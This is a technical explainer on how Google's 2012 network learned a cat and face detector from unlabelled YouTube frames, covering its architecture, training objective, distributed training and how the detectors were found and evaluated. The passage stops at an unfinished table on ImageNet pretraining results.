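# Unsupervised Deep Learning on Large Image Datasets, and Why Its Features Are Hard to Interpret

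## Learning from images without labels: the background

Unsupervised deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data without human labels. For images, the data are thousands or millions of photographs or video frames, with no record of what they show. After training, parts of the network respond to edges, textures, object parts or whole faces. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes a Google network that became sensitive to cat faces after training on YouTube frames. Its engineers had chosen the frames, the network's structure and the quantity that training minimised, but they had not specified a cat detector and had no list of what else the network had learned.

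### A network small enough to compute by hand

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture of a cat. Each pixel has three integers between 0 and 255, so the picture contains 1.44 million numbers. All of them can change when the camera moves, even though the cat is the same.

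A neural network turns such a list of numbers into other numbers. Take a picture with only two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The following network uses weights from Shen (2026), in *Neural Networks II*, an MIT lecture:

h₁ = σ(5x₁ − 5x₂ + 1)

h₂ = σ(−5x₁ + 5x₂ + 1)

g = −3h₁ − 3h₂

Each line describes a neuron (or unit), which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, usually with a constant. The first two neurons then pass the sum through an activation function, here the sigmoid σ, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A neuron's output for a given picture is its activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a deep network has many layers. Here, h₁ and h₂ form one layer and g is in the next.

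| Picture | h₁ | h₂ | Output g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels equal | 0.73 | 0.73 | −4.39 |
| Left white, right black | 0.998 | 0.018 | −3.05 |
| Left black, right white | 0.018 | 0.998 | −3.05 |

The output is higher when the two pixels differ, whichever is brighter, so this is a very small edge detector. It depends on the sigmoid, because without it the pixel terms cancel and g is −6 for every picture. More generally, stacked layers without an activation function amount to a single linear classifier (Li, Adeli and colleagues, *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, 2025).

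Training normally finds the weights, which are given in advance here. It starts from random values and uses a training objective (or loss), a number that is large when the network does badly. Suppose the objective is the squared difference between g and a target, and the target for a uniform picture is −5. The network outputs −4.39, so the loss is 0.38. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes as a weight changes. For the weight between h₁ and the output, the slope is 2 × (−4.39 + 5) × 0.73, or about 0.9. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from −3 to −3.09, the output moves to −4.45 and the loss falls to 0.30. Real training repeats this for all the weights together, using a few pictures at a time.

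### Three ways to get a cat recogniser

| Route | What people supply | What training fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Each feature to look for, and the code that detects and combines them | Nothing |
| Labelled pictures | Architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), training code, objective, pictures, a label for each picture | The weights |
| Unlabelled pictures | Architecture, training code, pictures, an objective computed from the pictures alone | The weights |

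For a long time programmers took the first route. *Computer Vision*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Central Florida, explains how to detect a kitten this way. The programmer picks a distinguishing feature, such as whiskers, describes it mathematically (whiskers are nearly horizontal lines), and writes code to find it. The low-level tools were small grids of numbers chosen by hand. One grid for vertical lines has three identical rows of 0, −1, 1. The program lays it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it, and adds the results. A black column beside a white one gives 3, and a uniform patch gives 0. Programmers have to repeat all this work for every new class of object.

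In the ImageNet contest, programs had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes. The winning programs in 2010 and 2011 were hand-engineered and had error rates of about 30%. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet, trained on labelled pictures, cut the error rate to 15%. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) recall in *Deep Learning for AI* that vision researchers then rapidly dropped their hand-engineered methods.

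In supervised learning, the objective compares the network's scores with a label provided by a person. Li and colleagues work through a four-pixel example in which one set of weights gives a cat score of −96.8 and a dog score of 437.9. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is high, and gradient descent changes the weights. Nobody specifies what whiskers look like. The "cat" output means cat because the programmer tied it to that label, but the neurons in the layers below have no assigned meaning.

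Without labels, the training target has to come from the image itself. The simplest example is the autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the image x into a code and a decoder produces a reconstruction x̃ from that code. The loss is the sum of (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)² over all pixels j. The code needs some restriction, usually on its size, because otherwise the network can copy its input. Self-supervised learning is the wider family of unsupervised methods in which the network solves a task made from the data, such as predicting a hidden part of the image.

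Labels are expensive, and each one carries little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average, which is about ten bits for 1,000 categories. An image contains far more information, but training a network to reconstruct pixels doesn't specify that it should detect cats. If a cat detector forms, it does so because it helps with reconstruction, and researchers still need labelled cat pictures to find it after training.

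### Representations, features, directions and probes

The representation (or embedding) of a picture, or of a patch of it, is the list of activations a network produces for it. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a set of course notes, distinguishes the representation from the weights. The weights stay fixed after training, and applying them to a particular picture produces its activations. In the two-pixel network, the first layer's representation of a uniform picture is (0.73, 0.73).

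A feature is a property of images that the network encodes, and it can be spread across several neurons. In the two-pixel network, "the pixels differ" is a feature, but h₁ alone does not encode it in a simple way because h₁ rises for one kind of edge and falls for the other. The sum h₁ + h₂ does, since it is 1.46 for a uniform picture and 1.02 for either edge. A weighted combination of neurons, such as this sum, is called a direction in the representation. Another direction, h₁ − h₂, encodes which pixel is brighter.

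Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether a representation holds some piece of information. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier, with labels, on the activations of one layer of a frozen network. They compare the probe, which never alters the network, to a thermometer. In ResNet-50, a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, probes for the 1,000 classes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% at the last layer probed, and the error fell almost steadily in between.

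That fall means that a linear classifier can use information about the classes more easily in later layers, not that those layers hold more of it. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so the information can only stay the same or shrink. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same file shown as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to react.

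They also ran probes on a small network for handwritten digits before any training, when all its weights were random. The error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A probe can therefore do well on features that training did not produce, so its score means little without an untrained network for comparison.

### Sparse coding: edges from unlabelled photographs

The idea that useful features can be learned from unlabelled images predates the deep networks that made it famous. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges and bars at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field investigated whether the cells respond this way because it is an efficient way to describe natural scenes.

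They modelled a patch of image I as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an amount aᵢ. The patterns are the same for all images, and the amounts differ from one image to the next. Leaving out a scaling constant, the objective was to minimise

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second, weighted by λ, penalises spreading activity over many patterns. One of the functions they used was S(a) = log(1 + a²). With two patterns, S sums to 1.39 for the amounts (1, 1) but only 1.10 for (1.41, 0), a vector of the same length. The penalty therefore favours "sparse" codes, in which few patterns are active.

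During training, the program held the patterns fixed and found the amounts that minimised E for each patch. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns by gradient descent. The patches were 16 by 16 pixels and came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The system had 192 patterns, which began as random values. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority had become small, oriented and edge-like, similar to what physiologists measure in simple cells.

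The objective has no term for edges, so they must come from the photographs combined with the sparseness requirement. Olshausen and Field had good evidence that both matter. When they trained the same system on artificial images made of isolated pixels, it learned isolated pixels, and when they trained it on images made of gratings, it learned gratings. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds the patterns with the most variance, did not produce localised edges. Its patterns looked the same even when the images' phases had been scrambled, which destroys edges.

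Such methods stopped there partly because of their architecture. Sparse coding has a single layer and can only add patterns together. A cat can face left or right and sit near or far, and no fixed pattern of pixels covers all these cases. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels also rarely holds a whole animal. Olshausen and Field left open how to explain the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway.

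The obvious remedy was to add layers, because each layer can combine the features of the one below. By the mid-2000s researchers were stacking autoencoders. The first layer learns to rebuild the picture, the second learns to rebuild the activations of the first, and so on. But in 2012 Le and colleagues found that most of these algorithms had still only learned to detect edges or blobs. They suspected the cause was slow training, which had led researchers to shrink their datasets and models and typically use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. This suspicion was reasonable, since depth alone had not been enough. One earlier group did get a face detector from a deep network without labelling individual pictures, but it had trained only on aligned images of faces, so people had already done much of the sorting.

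### What "what did it learn?" can mean

The question "what did the network learn?" can mean what makes a feature respond, what concept it matches, or what the network uses it for. The distinction hardly seems to matter for edge detectors, which are easy to describe, but it matters a lot for more complicated features.

The neuron h₁ in the two-pixel network shows that what a neuron responds to, whether it matches a concept, and how the network uses it are separate questions. It responds when the left pixel is brighter than the right one, which anyone can check by trying different pictures. Whether it matches a concept depends on a person's labels and on the test pictures. If every cat in a test set were a white cat on the left of a dark background, h₁ would look like an excellent cat detector. How the network uses h₁ depends on what comes after it. If the weight between h₁ and the output changed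 from −3 to 0, h₁ would still respond to the same pictures and match the same concept, but the network would no longer use it.

People most often confuse matching with use when they interpret linear probes. A network may not use the information a probe finds in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a representation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed a network uses whatever a probe can find.

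*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in pictures. These networks keep a separate representation, called a token, for each patch of the image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens with ones from another picture did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. Replacement is also limited, since it shows that a token matters but not whether the token carries the count or an intermediate signal that later layers turn into the count.

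## How the 2012 Google network was trained on ten million YouTube frames

Before 2012, stacked autoencoders mostly learned to detect only edges and blobs. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether the same kind of method could learn to detect faces if they enlarged the images, the dataset and the network all at once.

### The frames

The Google researchers took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, because frames from the same video are often nearly identical. Each frame was a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels, stored as 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Training used only these numbers, without the videos' titles or tags.

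To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran a face detector from OpenCV, a free software library, on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels. The detector found faces in fewer than 3% of them. The share of frames with a face was probably much higher, because each patch covered only 9% of a frame. The faces also varied in position, size and orientation, unlike the aligned faces in the earlier work that had produced a face detector.

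Before training, the researchers whitened the frames. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives each input value a mean of zero and a variance of one, and removes the correlations between values. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so without whitening, large areas of light and dark would dominate the reconstruction error.

### One stage, repeated three times

The network has nine layers arranged in three stages, each with a filtering layer, a pooling layer and a normalisation layer.

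A filter is a neuron whose inputs all come from one small window. It works like the hand-written grid for vertical lines, except that training sets the weights. The windows are 18 by 18 pixels and cover all three colours, so a filter in the first stage has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 weights. The filter's response doesn't pass through a sigmoid, so it can be positive or negative. A map is a set of filters that together cover the whole picture, and each stage has eight maps.

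Most image networks are convolutional, which means all the filters in a map have the same weights and differ only in position. In this network every position has its own weights, and that accounts for nearly all of its size. If the windows sit at every possible position, giving 183 × 183 per frame, and pooling and normalisation each trim four pixels off the width, the three stages have about 260, 518 and 367 million filter weights. The later stages have more because their windows cover eight maps instead of three colours. The total is 1.145 billion, close to the 1.15 billion parameters given in *Tera-scale deep learning*, a talk about the project (Le, 2012). If the filters in each map shared their weights, the same network would need only about 49,000.

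Each neuron in the pooling layer performs L2 pooling on a 5 by 5 block of neighbouring filters from one map. It squares their 25 responses, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The blocks overlap, and their weights are equal and stay fixed throughout training.

Local contrast normalisation then subtracts from each pooled value a weighted average of the neighbouring values across all eight maps. It divides the result by the typical size of such differences nearby, or by 0.01 if that is larger, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero in blank areas. For example, if a pooling neuron outputs 10 where the local average is 8 and the typical difference is 1, the normalised value is (10 − 8)/1 = 2. If the same scene has twice the contrast, the numbers become 20, 16 and 2, and the result is still 2. Later stages therefore receive much the same input from a dim picture as from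 a bright one.

Squaring, taking roots and dividing also provide the nonlinearity that stacked layers need.

### The objective

For each stage, training looks for the weights W₁ and W₂ that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

where i runs over the m training examples and j over the k pools of the stage.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x⁽ⁱ⁾ | Example number i: a whitened frame for the first stage, the output of the stage below for the others |
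| W₁ | Encoding weights, with one column for each filter |
| W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ | The list of filter responses to that example |
| W₂ | Decoding weights, which turn the responses back into an approximation of x⁽ⁱ⁾ |
| ‖…‖² | The sum of the squared differences over all the numbers in the example |
| Hⱼ | The fixed weights of pool j, equal for the filters in the pool and zero for all others |
| ε | A small positive constant, which keeps the slope well defined when every response in a pool is zero |
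| λ | The weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error, here 0.1 |

The square after the bracket applies to each response separately, so the expression under the root is, apart from ε, the sum of squares that the pooling layer computes. The penalty therefore adds up the outputs of the pools.

The formula has the same two parts as the one for sparse coding, but the responses come from a single multiplication by W₁ᵀ rather than a search for the best amounts. The penalty also applies to whole pools instead of individual filters, which is important for what the filters learn.

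The reconstruction error keeps training from setting every weight to zero, which would minimize the objective if it contained only the penalty. Independent component analysis (ICA), the method this objective is based on, avoids this by requiring the filters to be orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. The filters can't all be orthogonal here because they outnumber the input values. By the count above, the first stage has about 268,000 filters for 120,000 values.

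Le, Karpenko and colleagues report in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* that when researchers applied the requirement only to filters at the same position, filters at neighbouring positions often became copies of each other. Their method replaces the requirement with a reconstruction error for the whole image, which discourages copies because the filters together have to account for everything in it. The method is also less sensitive to imperfect whitening, which helps with large images because exact whitening of 200 by 200 images involves a 40,000 by 40,000 covariance matrix.

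As written, the 2012 formula allows the penalty to be lowered just by rescaling the weights. If W₁ shrinks to a tenth of its size and W₂ grows tenfold, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls to about a tenth. Many autoencoders avoid this problem by using the same weights for encoding and decoding, but Le and colleagues used separate weights because this made the work easier to divide among machines and gave better features. Coates, Huval and colleagues rebuilt the network on a much smaller cluster in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). They prevented the problem by fixing the length of every filter at 1 and reusing the encoding weights for decoding.

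The network's training objective is the sum of the objectives for its three stages, and training adjusts all the weights together. The first stage reconstructs the frame itself, while the second and third each reconstruct the output of the stage below. The decoding weights are needed only during training, because computing the features of a new picture takes just the filters, pooling and normalisation.

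### Why the penalty groups filters that fire together

If two filters respond to a picture with values of 3 and 4, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 when they are in the same pool and 3 + 4 = 7 when they are in different pools. These figures leave out ε, and multiplying them by λ gives 0.5 and 0.7. The responses and the reconstruction are the same in both cases, but the penalty is lower when the active filters share a pool.

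Over many pictures, this favours pools whose members are active at the same time. For example, filters A and B might respond to picture 1 with 3 and 4, and filters C and D to picture 2 with 3 and 4, while all other responses are zero.

| Pools | Penalty for picture 1 | Penalty for picture 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 5 + 0 | 0 + 5 | 10 |
| A with C, B with D | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 14 |

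The pools are fixed blocks of neighbouring filters. Training changes the filters' weights, not their pools, so that neighbours come to respond to patterns that tend to occur together. The pools also overlap in the real network. A filter away from the border belongs to 25 of them, which pushes it to become similar to its neighbours on every side.

It isn't obvious from the formula which patterns will end up together. Hyvärinen and Hoyer had studied this on a much smaller scale in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images using Extensions of ICA*, using 16-by-16-pixel patches from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They trained 40 separate pools of four filters each. The filters in a pool came to have about the same orientation and stripe width, and nearly the same position, but differed in phase, which is exactly where the light and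 dark stripes fall. The model favoured only sparse activity across the pools, and this grouping emerged because filters for similar edges in nearly the same place tend to be active together in photographs of natural scenes.

### How pooling tolerates shifts and distortions

A pool of such filters gives nearly the same output when an edge moves a little. Le illustrates this with two filters that each respond with 1 to the same edge, but at different locations. The pool outputs √(1² + 0²) = 1 when the edge is at the first location and √(0² + 1²) = 1 when it moves to the second. Squaring also removes the sign, so a change from dark to light counts the same as a change from light to dark. The drawback is that the pool's output no longer contains the edge's exact position.

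In a convolutional network, the filters in a pool are shifted copies of one another, so the pool can only learn to tolerate shifts. The 2012 network used separate weights mainly so that its pools could learn to tolerate other changes too. If neighbouring filters respond to edges at slightly different angles, their pool tolerates small rotations, and if they respond to a pattern at slightly different sizes, it tolerates changes of size. Le, Ngiam and colleagues had found in *Tiled convolutional neural networks* that such pools could learn from unlabelled pictures to tolerate both rotation and scaling.

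The evidence that this improves recognition was weaker. That paper compared different degrees of weight sharing on NORB, a set of objects photographed from many angles. When the filters were learned only from unlabelled data, the version that did best in validation was an ordinary convolutional network, which scored 94.5% on the test set. It had 48 maps, partly because sharing weights makes it practical to use more maps. A version in which only every second filter shared its weights reached 96.1%, but it had also been trained with labels. Dropping weight sharing completely, as the 2012 network did, was therefore a reasonable bet, but these results did not show it was the best choice.

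### From small windows to large patterns

After normalisation, the output of a stage is an image with eight channels, which the next stage processes as if they were colours. Its filters also have windows of 18 by 18, but each value in the window already summarises a patch of the frame. If the windows move one pixel at a time, as in the weight count above, a filter depends on a patch of the frame 18 pixels wide in the first stage, 43 in the second and 68 in the third. The third-stage patch can contain a whole face if the face is fairly small in the frame.

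The stages also differ in the patterns they can detect. A first-stage filter can only respond to a fixed arrangement of light, dark and colour. A second-stage filter combines pools, so it could respond to a corner by giving high weights to a pool for horizontal edges and a pool for vertical edges just below it. Because the pools tolerate small shifts, the edges wouldn't have to be in exactly the right places. A third-stage filter can combine such shapes in the same way, and it inherits the tolerance of both stages below it.

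Le and colleagues illustrated this progression in their conference slides with a sequence from pixels to edges, parts of faces, and whole faces. The pictures came from a network that Andrew Ng, one of the paper's authors, had helped build in 2009, so they show what stacking can do, but not what the middle stages of the 2012 network learned.

### A thousand machines

Training took three days according to the paper, or a week according to the slides, on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. One reason for using so many machines was memory. At four bytes per weight, the filters take up about 4.6 gigabytes, and the decoding weights take up as much again. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, explains that the graphics processors other researchers used to speed up training typically had less than 6 gigabytes. The same paper describes DistBelief,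 the software Google developed to train such networks on ordinary processors.

DistBelief ran several copies of the network at once and divided each copy among 169 machines by position, so that one machine might hold the weights for the left side of the picture and another the weights for the centre. Because the windows are small, the machines only had to exchange values near the borders between their regions, which made training much faster. Dean and colleagues found that an image network with 1.7 billion parameters and local windows ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. A speech network in which every neuron connected to the whole layer below was fastest on eight machines, at only 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more machines slowed it down.

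The software also ran five copies of the network at once, each on its own fifth of the frames. Before processing each batch of 100 frames, a copy fetched the current shared weights from a set of parameter servers. It then computed the gradient for the batch and sent it to the servers, which used it to update the weights. One pass through all ten million frames therefore required 100,000 updates.

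The copies sent their updates asynchronously, without waiting for each other. Suppose a weight is 2.00 when copy A fetches it. While A is working, copy B sends an update that lowers the weight to 1.90. A's gradient, which was computed for 2.00, is then applied to 1.90. Asynchronous updates allow such errors, but a slow machine delays only its own copy instead of all five. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that little theory showed these updates to be safe for deep networks, but they found that they worked remarkably well in practice.

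### Why they thought scale was missing

In the Google blog post *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) write that most networks at the time had between 1 and 10 million connections. They suspected that much larger ones would be significantly more accurate. The frames were also larger than usual. Each had 39 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 picture, so it could show an object in its surroundings in enough detail to recognise it.

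They also had some experimental evidence from networks with a single layer. Adam Coates and others had found that accuracy rose with the number of features for every algorithm they tried. Ng (2013) concludes from results on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, that the choice of algorithm matters but that scaling to many features is a big advantage. These experiments measured how well a classifier trained with labels could use the features. They are good evidence that more features help with classification, but they don't show that a larger network will develop a neuron for a whole object.

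The 2012 experiment does not isolate the effect of scale either, because it used larger pictures, more of them and a larger network than most earlier work, and any of these could have made the difference. When Le and colleagues varied the size of the windows and the number of maps, accuracy on faces changed only slightly.

Two related projects weaken the case for sheer size. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng got features sensitive to faces from a simpler system based on clustering, which groups similar inputs. When Coates and colleagues trained a version of the Google network with 11 billion parameters, its best neurons were less selective for faces, bodies and cats than those of their version with 1.8 billion. Adding nonlinearities and tuning the settings extensively helped only slightly, and the researchers suggest that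 networks of this size may need new algorithms or methods of analysis.

The original network was trained on a thousand machines. A year later, Coates and colleagues could train a network with a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines, each with four graphics processors. I think the evidence suggests Le and colleagues were right that earlier experiments had been too small to test the idea, even if no one knew how much of each ingredient was necessary.

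### What the programmers specified

The programmers chose the source of the frames, their size and the whitening. They also chose the number of stages and maps, the sizes of the windows and pools, the objective and the value of λ. Many of the sizes were compromises to fit the available computers. Fixing the pools in advance built in the assumption that a good feature should tolerate small changes.

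The researchers did not choose what each filter would respond to or which kinds of change each pool would tolerate. The training objective contains only pixel values, weights and constants. No term in it depends on whether a frame shows a cat, a face or any other object, or rewards a neuron for matching a category that people have a word for.

Dean and Ng write that they hypothesised the network would learn to recognise common objects in the videos, and cats and people are common on YouTube. The programmers didn't name any objects for the network, but their choice of videos influenced which ones it could learn.

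An employee's blog post at the time, Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, explains the face feature as a compact way for the network to reconstruct its inputs. This is plausible if "compact" means that few pools are active at once, but it can't mean that the code is short, since the first stage has more filters than the frame has numbers. The explanation also fits any other pattern frequent enough to help with reconstruction, whether or not people would recognise it as an object. *Scalable feature learning* (Le, 2013) reports using the same basic method to learn features from data for identifying activities in videos and cancers in medical images.

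## How the cat detector was found, and what the tests showed

Training did not identify what each neuron in the Google researchers' network detected. The top layer has about 125,000 neurons, assuming, as in the weight count above, that the windows sit at every possible position. The researchers needed some labels to find a cat neuron in the network, although they had trained it without any.

### Guessing a concept and testing for it

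Le and colleagues first tested for faces, using 37,000 pictures. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of people, and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. After finding a neuron that responded to faces, they guessed that the network might also have learned to detect cats and human bodies, which are common on YouTube. To test for cats, they used 10,000 cat faces from an existing dataset and 18,409 random ImageNet pictures. To test for bodies, they used 13,026 pictures with people and 23,974 without, all from a black-and-white benchmark for detecting pedestrians.

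The researchers resized the test pictures to fit the part of the frame from which a top-layer neuron receives input. By the earlier count, this is a patch about 76 pixels wide, or 14% of the frame's area. The test therefore measured whether a neuron could distinguish a patch filled by a cat face from one filled by something else. The researchers did not test the harder task of finding a cat somewhere in a larger scene.

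A neuron outputs a number, so they also had to choose a threshold above which the number counted as a "yes". For each neuron, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations on the test pictures and recorded the accuracy at the best one. They then reported the neuron with the highest accuracy.

Suppose a test has six pictures. A neuron outputs 1.5 and 0.2 for the two cat pictures, and 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and −1.0 for the other four.

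| Threshold | Cats above it | Other pictures above it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |

This neuron's score is 5 out of 6, or 83%, even though it detects only one of the two cats. With a threshold of 2, it classifies every image as "not a cat" and still gets four right.

The search uses the labels only to pick one neuron out of many, and doesn't change the network. The same search with pictures of bicycles would have produced a "best bicycle neuron", even if no neuron detected bicycles well. Calling the chosen neuron a "cat neuron" is therefore justified only if it scores well compared with a baseline.

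### What an accuracy of 74.8% means

The best neuron for cats classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, or 74.6% according to one of the paper's tables. The best neurons for bodies and faces reached 76.7% and 81.7%. In each test, about 35% of the pictures were positive examples, so a program that always answers "no" would be right 64.8% of the time.

In the cat test, the neuron classified about 21,250 of the 28,409 pictures correctly and misclassified about 7,160, a quarter of the total. Labeling every picture "not a cat" would have given about 2,840 fewer correct answers. Each cat the neuron found adds one correct answer to that baseline and each false alarm takes one away, so it must have found about 2,840 more cats than it had false alarms. It could have found 5,000 of the 10,000 cats with 2,160 false alarms, or 8,000 with 5,160. Le and colleagues published histograms of the activations,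 but no counts that would show how many cats the neuron found.

The cat detector was not good enough to sell as a product. The result was still surprising because the detector was a single neuron in a network trained without labels, and it clearly beat the alternatives.

| Method | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
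| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means clustering | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Autoencoder with three layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Autoencoder with six layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Best neuron, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

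Depth alone doesn't explain the difference. The autoencoders also had local windows and trained on 1,000 machines for three days, but the six-layer version did worse than the three-layer one on faces and bodies. Contrast normalisation has no learned weights, but it mattered a great deal for cats. Without it, the best cat neuron was only 1.5 points better than the best linear filter.

The researchers ran the competing methods themselves. They tuned the settings of the autoencoders and of K-means only as far as their resources allowed, and for K-means they had to reduce the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels. A specialist in either method might have got better results with it.

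### Choosing the neuron on the test pictures

The procedure is flawed because the researchers chose the neuron and its threshold on the same pictures they used to report its accuracy. The usual practice is to choose on one set and report on another. With 125,000 neurons and 20 thresholds, they had 2.5 million combinations to choose from, and the best of so many will look somewhat better than it is.

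However, the baselines had the same advantage. The network with random weights has as many neurons as the trained one, and its best neuron reached only 66.0% on cats. For the linear filters, the researchers used 100,000 random patches from the training frames as templates. They scored every test picture by its cosine similarity to each patch, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. Then they tried 20 thresholds for each patch and kept the best one. The best result on cats was 67.8%, though the text of the paper gives 67.2%. Searching through 100,000 random patches thus gained up to three points over always answering "no", while the trained network gained ten.

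The test was also large enough to limit the effect of luck. An accuracy of about 75% on 28,409 pictures has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. Even if all 2.5 million combinations were independent, the luckiest would score about five standard errors too high, or 1.3 points.

A more serious worry is that the cat faces came from one collection and the other pictures from another, so a neuron could score well by responding to something typical of the cat collection, such as a close-up of a single object in the middle. The face test has the same problem. A crude difference between the collections, such as in brightness, would probably have helped the random network and the templates too, but a subtler one might not have. In the body test, however, both kinds of picture came from the same benchmark, and the trained neuron still beat the best linear filter by 8.6 points, compared with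 7.7 for faces and 7.0 for cats. It therefore seems unlikely that the neurons were merely telling two collections apart.

### Taking the faces out of the training frames

Le and colleagues also tested whether the face neuron's selectivity came from faces in the training frames. They removed every frame in which the OpenCV face detector found a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy on the face test fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter.

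The architecture and the objective stayed the same, so the drop must come from the change in the frames. This is good evidence that the network needs faces in its training data to develop a good face neuron. But frames with faces also tend to contain bodies, clothes and rooms, and removing them leaves fewer frames to train on, so the lack of faces may not explain the whole drop. The face detector will also have missed some faces. The 72.5% is still well above the 67.0% for random weights, perhaps because some patterns that help detect faces, such as round shapes with dark spots, also occur elsewhere.

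The researchers didn't report the same experiment for cats. They would have needed an automatic cat detector to find the frames to remove.

Le and colleagues tested whether the face neuron tolerates the kinds of change that pooling was meant to handle. They shifted and resized ten pictures of faces, and used ten sequences of a turning head from another database. Their slides plot the neuron's average response for shifts of up to 20 pixels, sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and turns of up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the neuron was robust to all three. Head turns are the most interesting case because they change which parts of the face are visible, and no programmer had built in a rule for them. But ten faces is a small sample, and the paper has no equivalent test for the cat neuron.

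### Two ways to picture what excites a neuron

A neuron can do well on a face test even if it responds most strongly to something other than a face. Le and colleagues therefore used two kinds of picture to check what the face, cat and body neurons responded to.

Top-responding images are the pictures in a collection that produce a neuron's highest activations. For the face neuron, the researchers showed the top 48 from the test set. These images are real photographs and easy to obtain, but they depend on the collection. About a third of the cat test consisted of cat faces, so cats had a good chance of appearing among the top images. If a neuron responds even more strongly to something that isn't in the collection, the top images can't show it. For example, the body neuron's top images were all black and white because every image in the body test was black and white.

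Feature visualisation avoids this by computing an image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible. Unlike training, it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The program looks for

x* = arg max f(x; W, H), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

where x is the image, f is the activation of the chosen neuron, and W and H are the network's weights. The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Otherwise the program could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

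The method works by gradient steps. For example, a neuron with two input pixels and output 3x₁ + 4x₂ gives 3 for the starting image (1, 0). The output rises by 3 per unit of the first pixel and by 4 per unit of the second, so the gradient is (3, 4). Adding half of the gradient to the image gives (2.5, 2), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.78, 0.62), which raises the output to 4.84. Another step gives (0.66, 0.75) and an output of 4.99. With further steps, the image converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the output is 5.

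In this example the best image has the same proportions as the weights, so the calculation isn't really necessary. For a neuron at the top of the 2012 network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the program has to search for the best image. Le and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would excite the neuron more. They also warn that the images that excite a neuron most can reflect noise. The two methods fail in different ways, so their agreement on faces for the face neuron is better evidence than either result alone. With either method, a person still has to look at the result and decide what it shows, and later experiments tested how reliably people can do that.

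### How much the unlabelled frames helped with ImageNet

The paper's other well-known result is a 70% relative improvement in recognising ImageNet's 22,000 categories. It used labels and a slightly different network. The researchers first trained this network without labels, a step called pretraining, on pictures from YouTube and ImageNet. They then added a classifier for each category on top, trained the classifiers with ImageNet's labels, and used the same labels to adjust the whole network. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights using only the labelled pictures.

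| | About 22,000 categories | About 10,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
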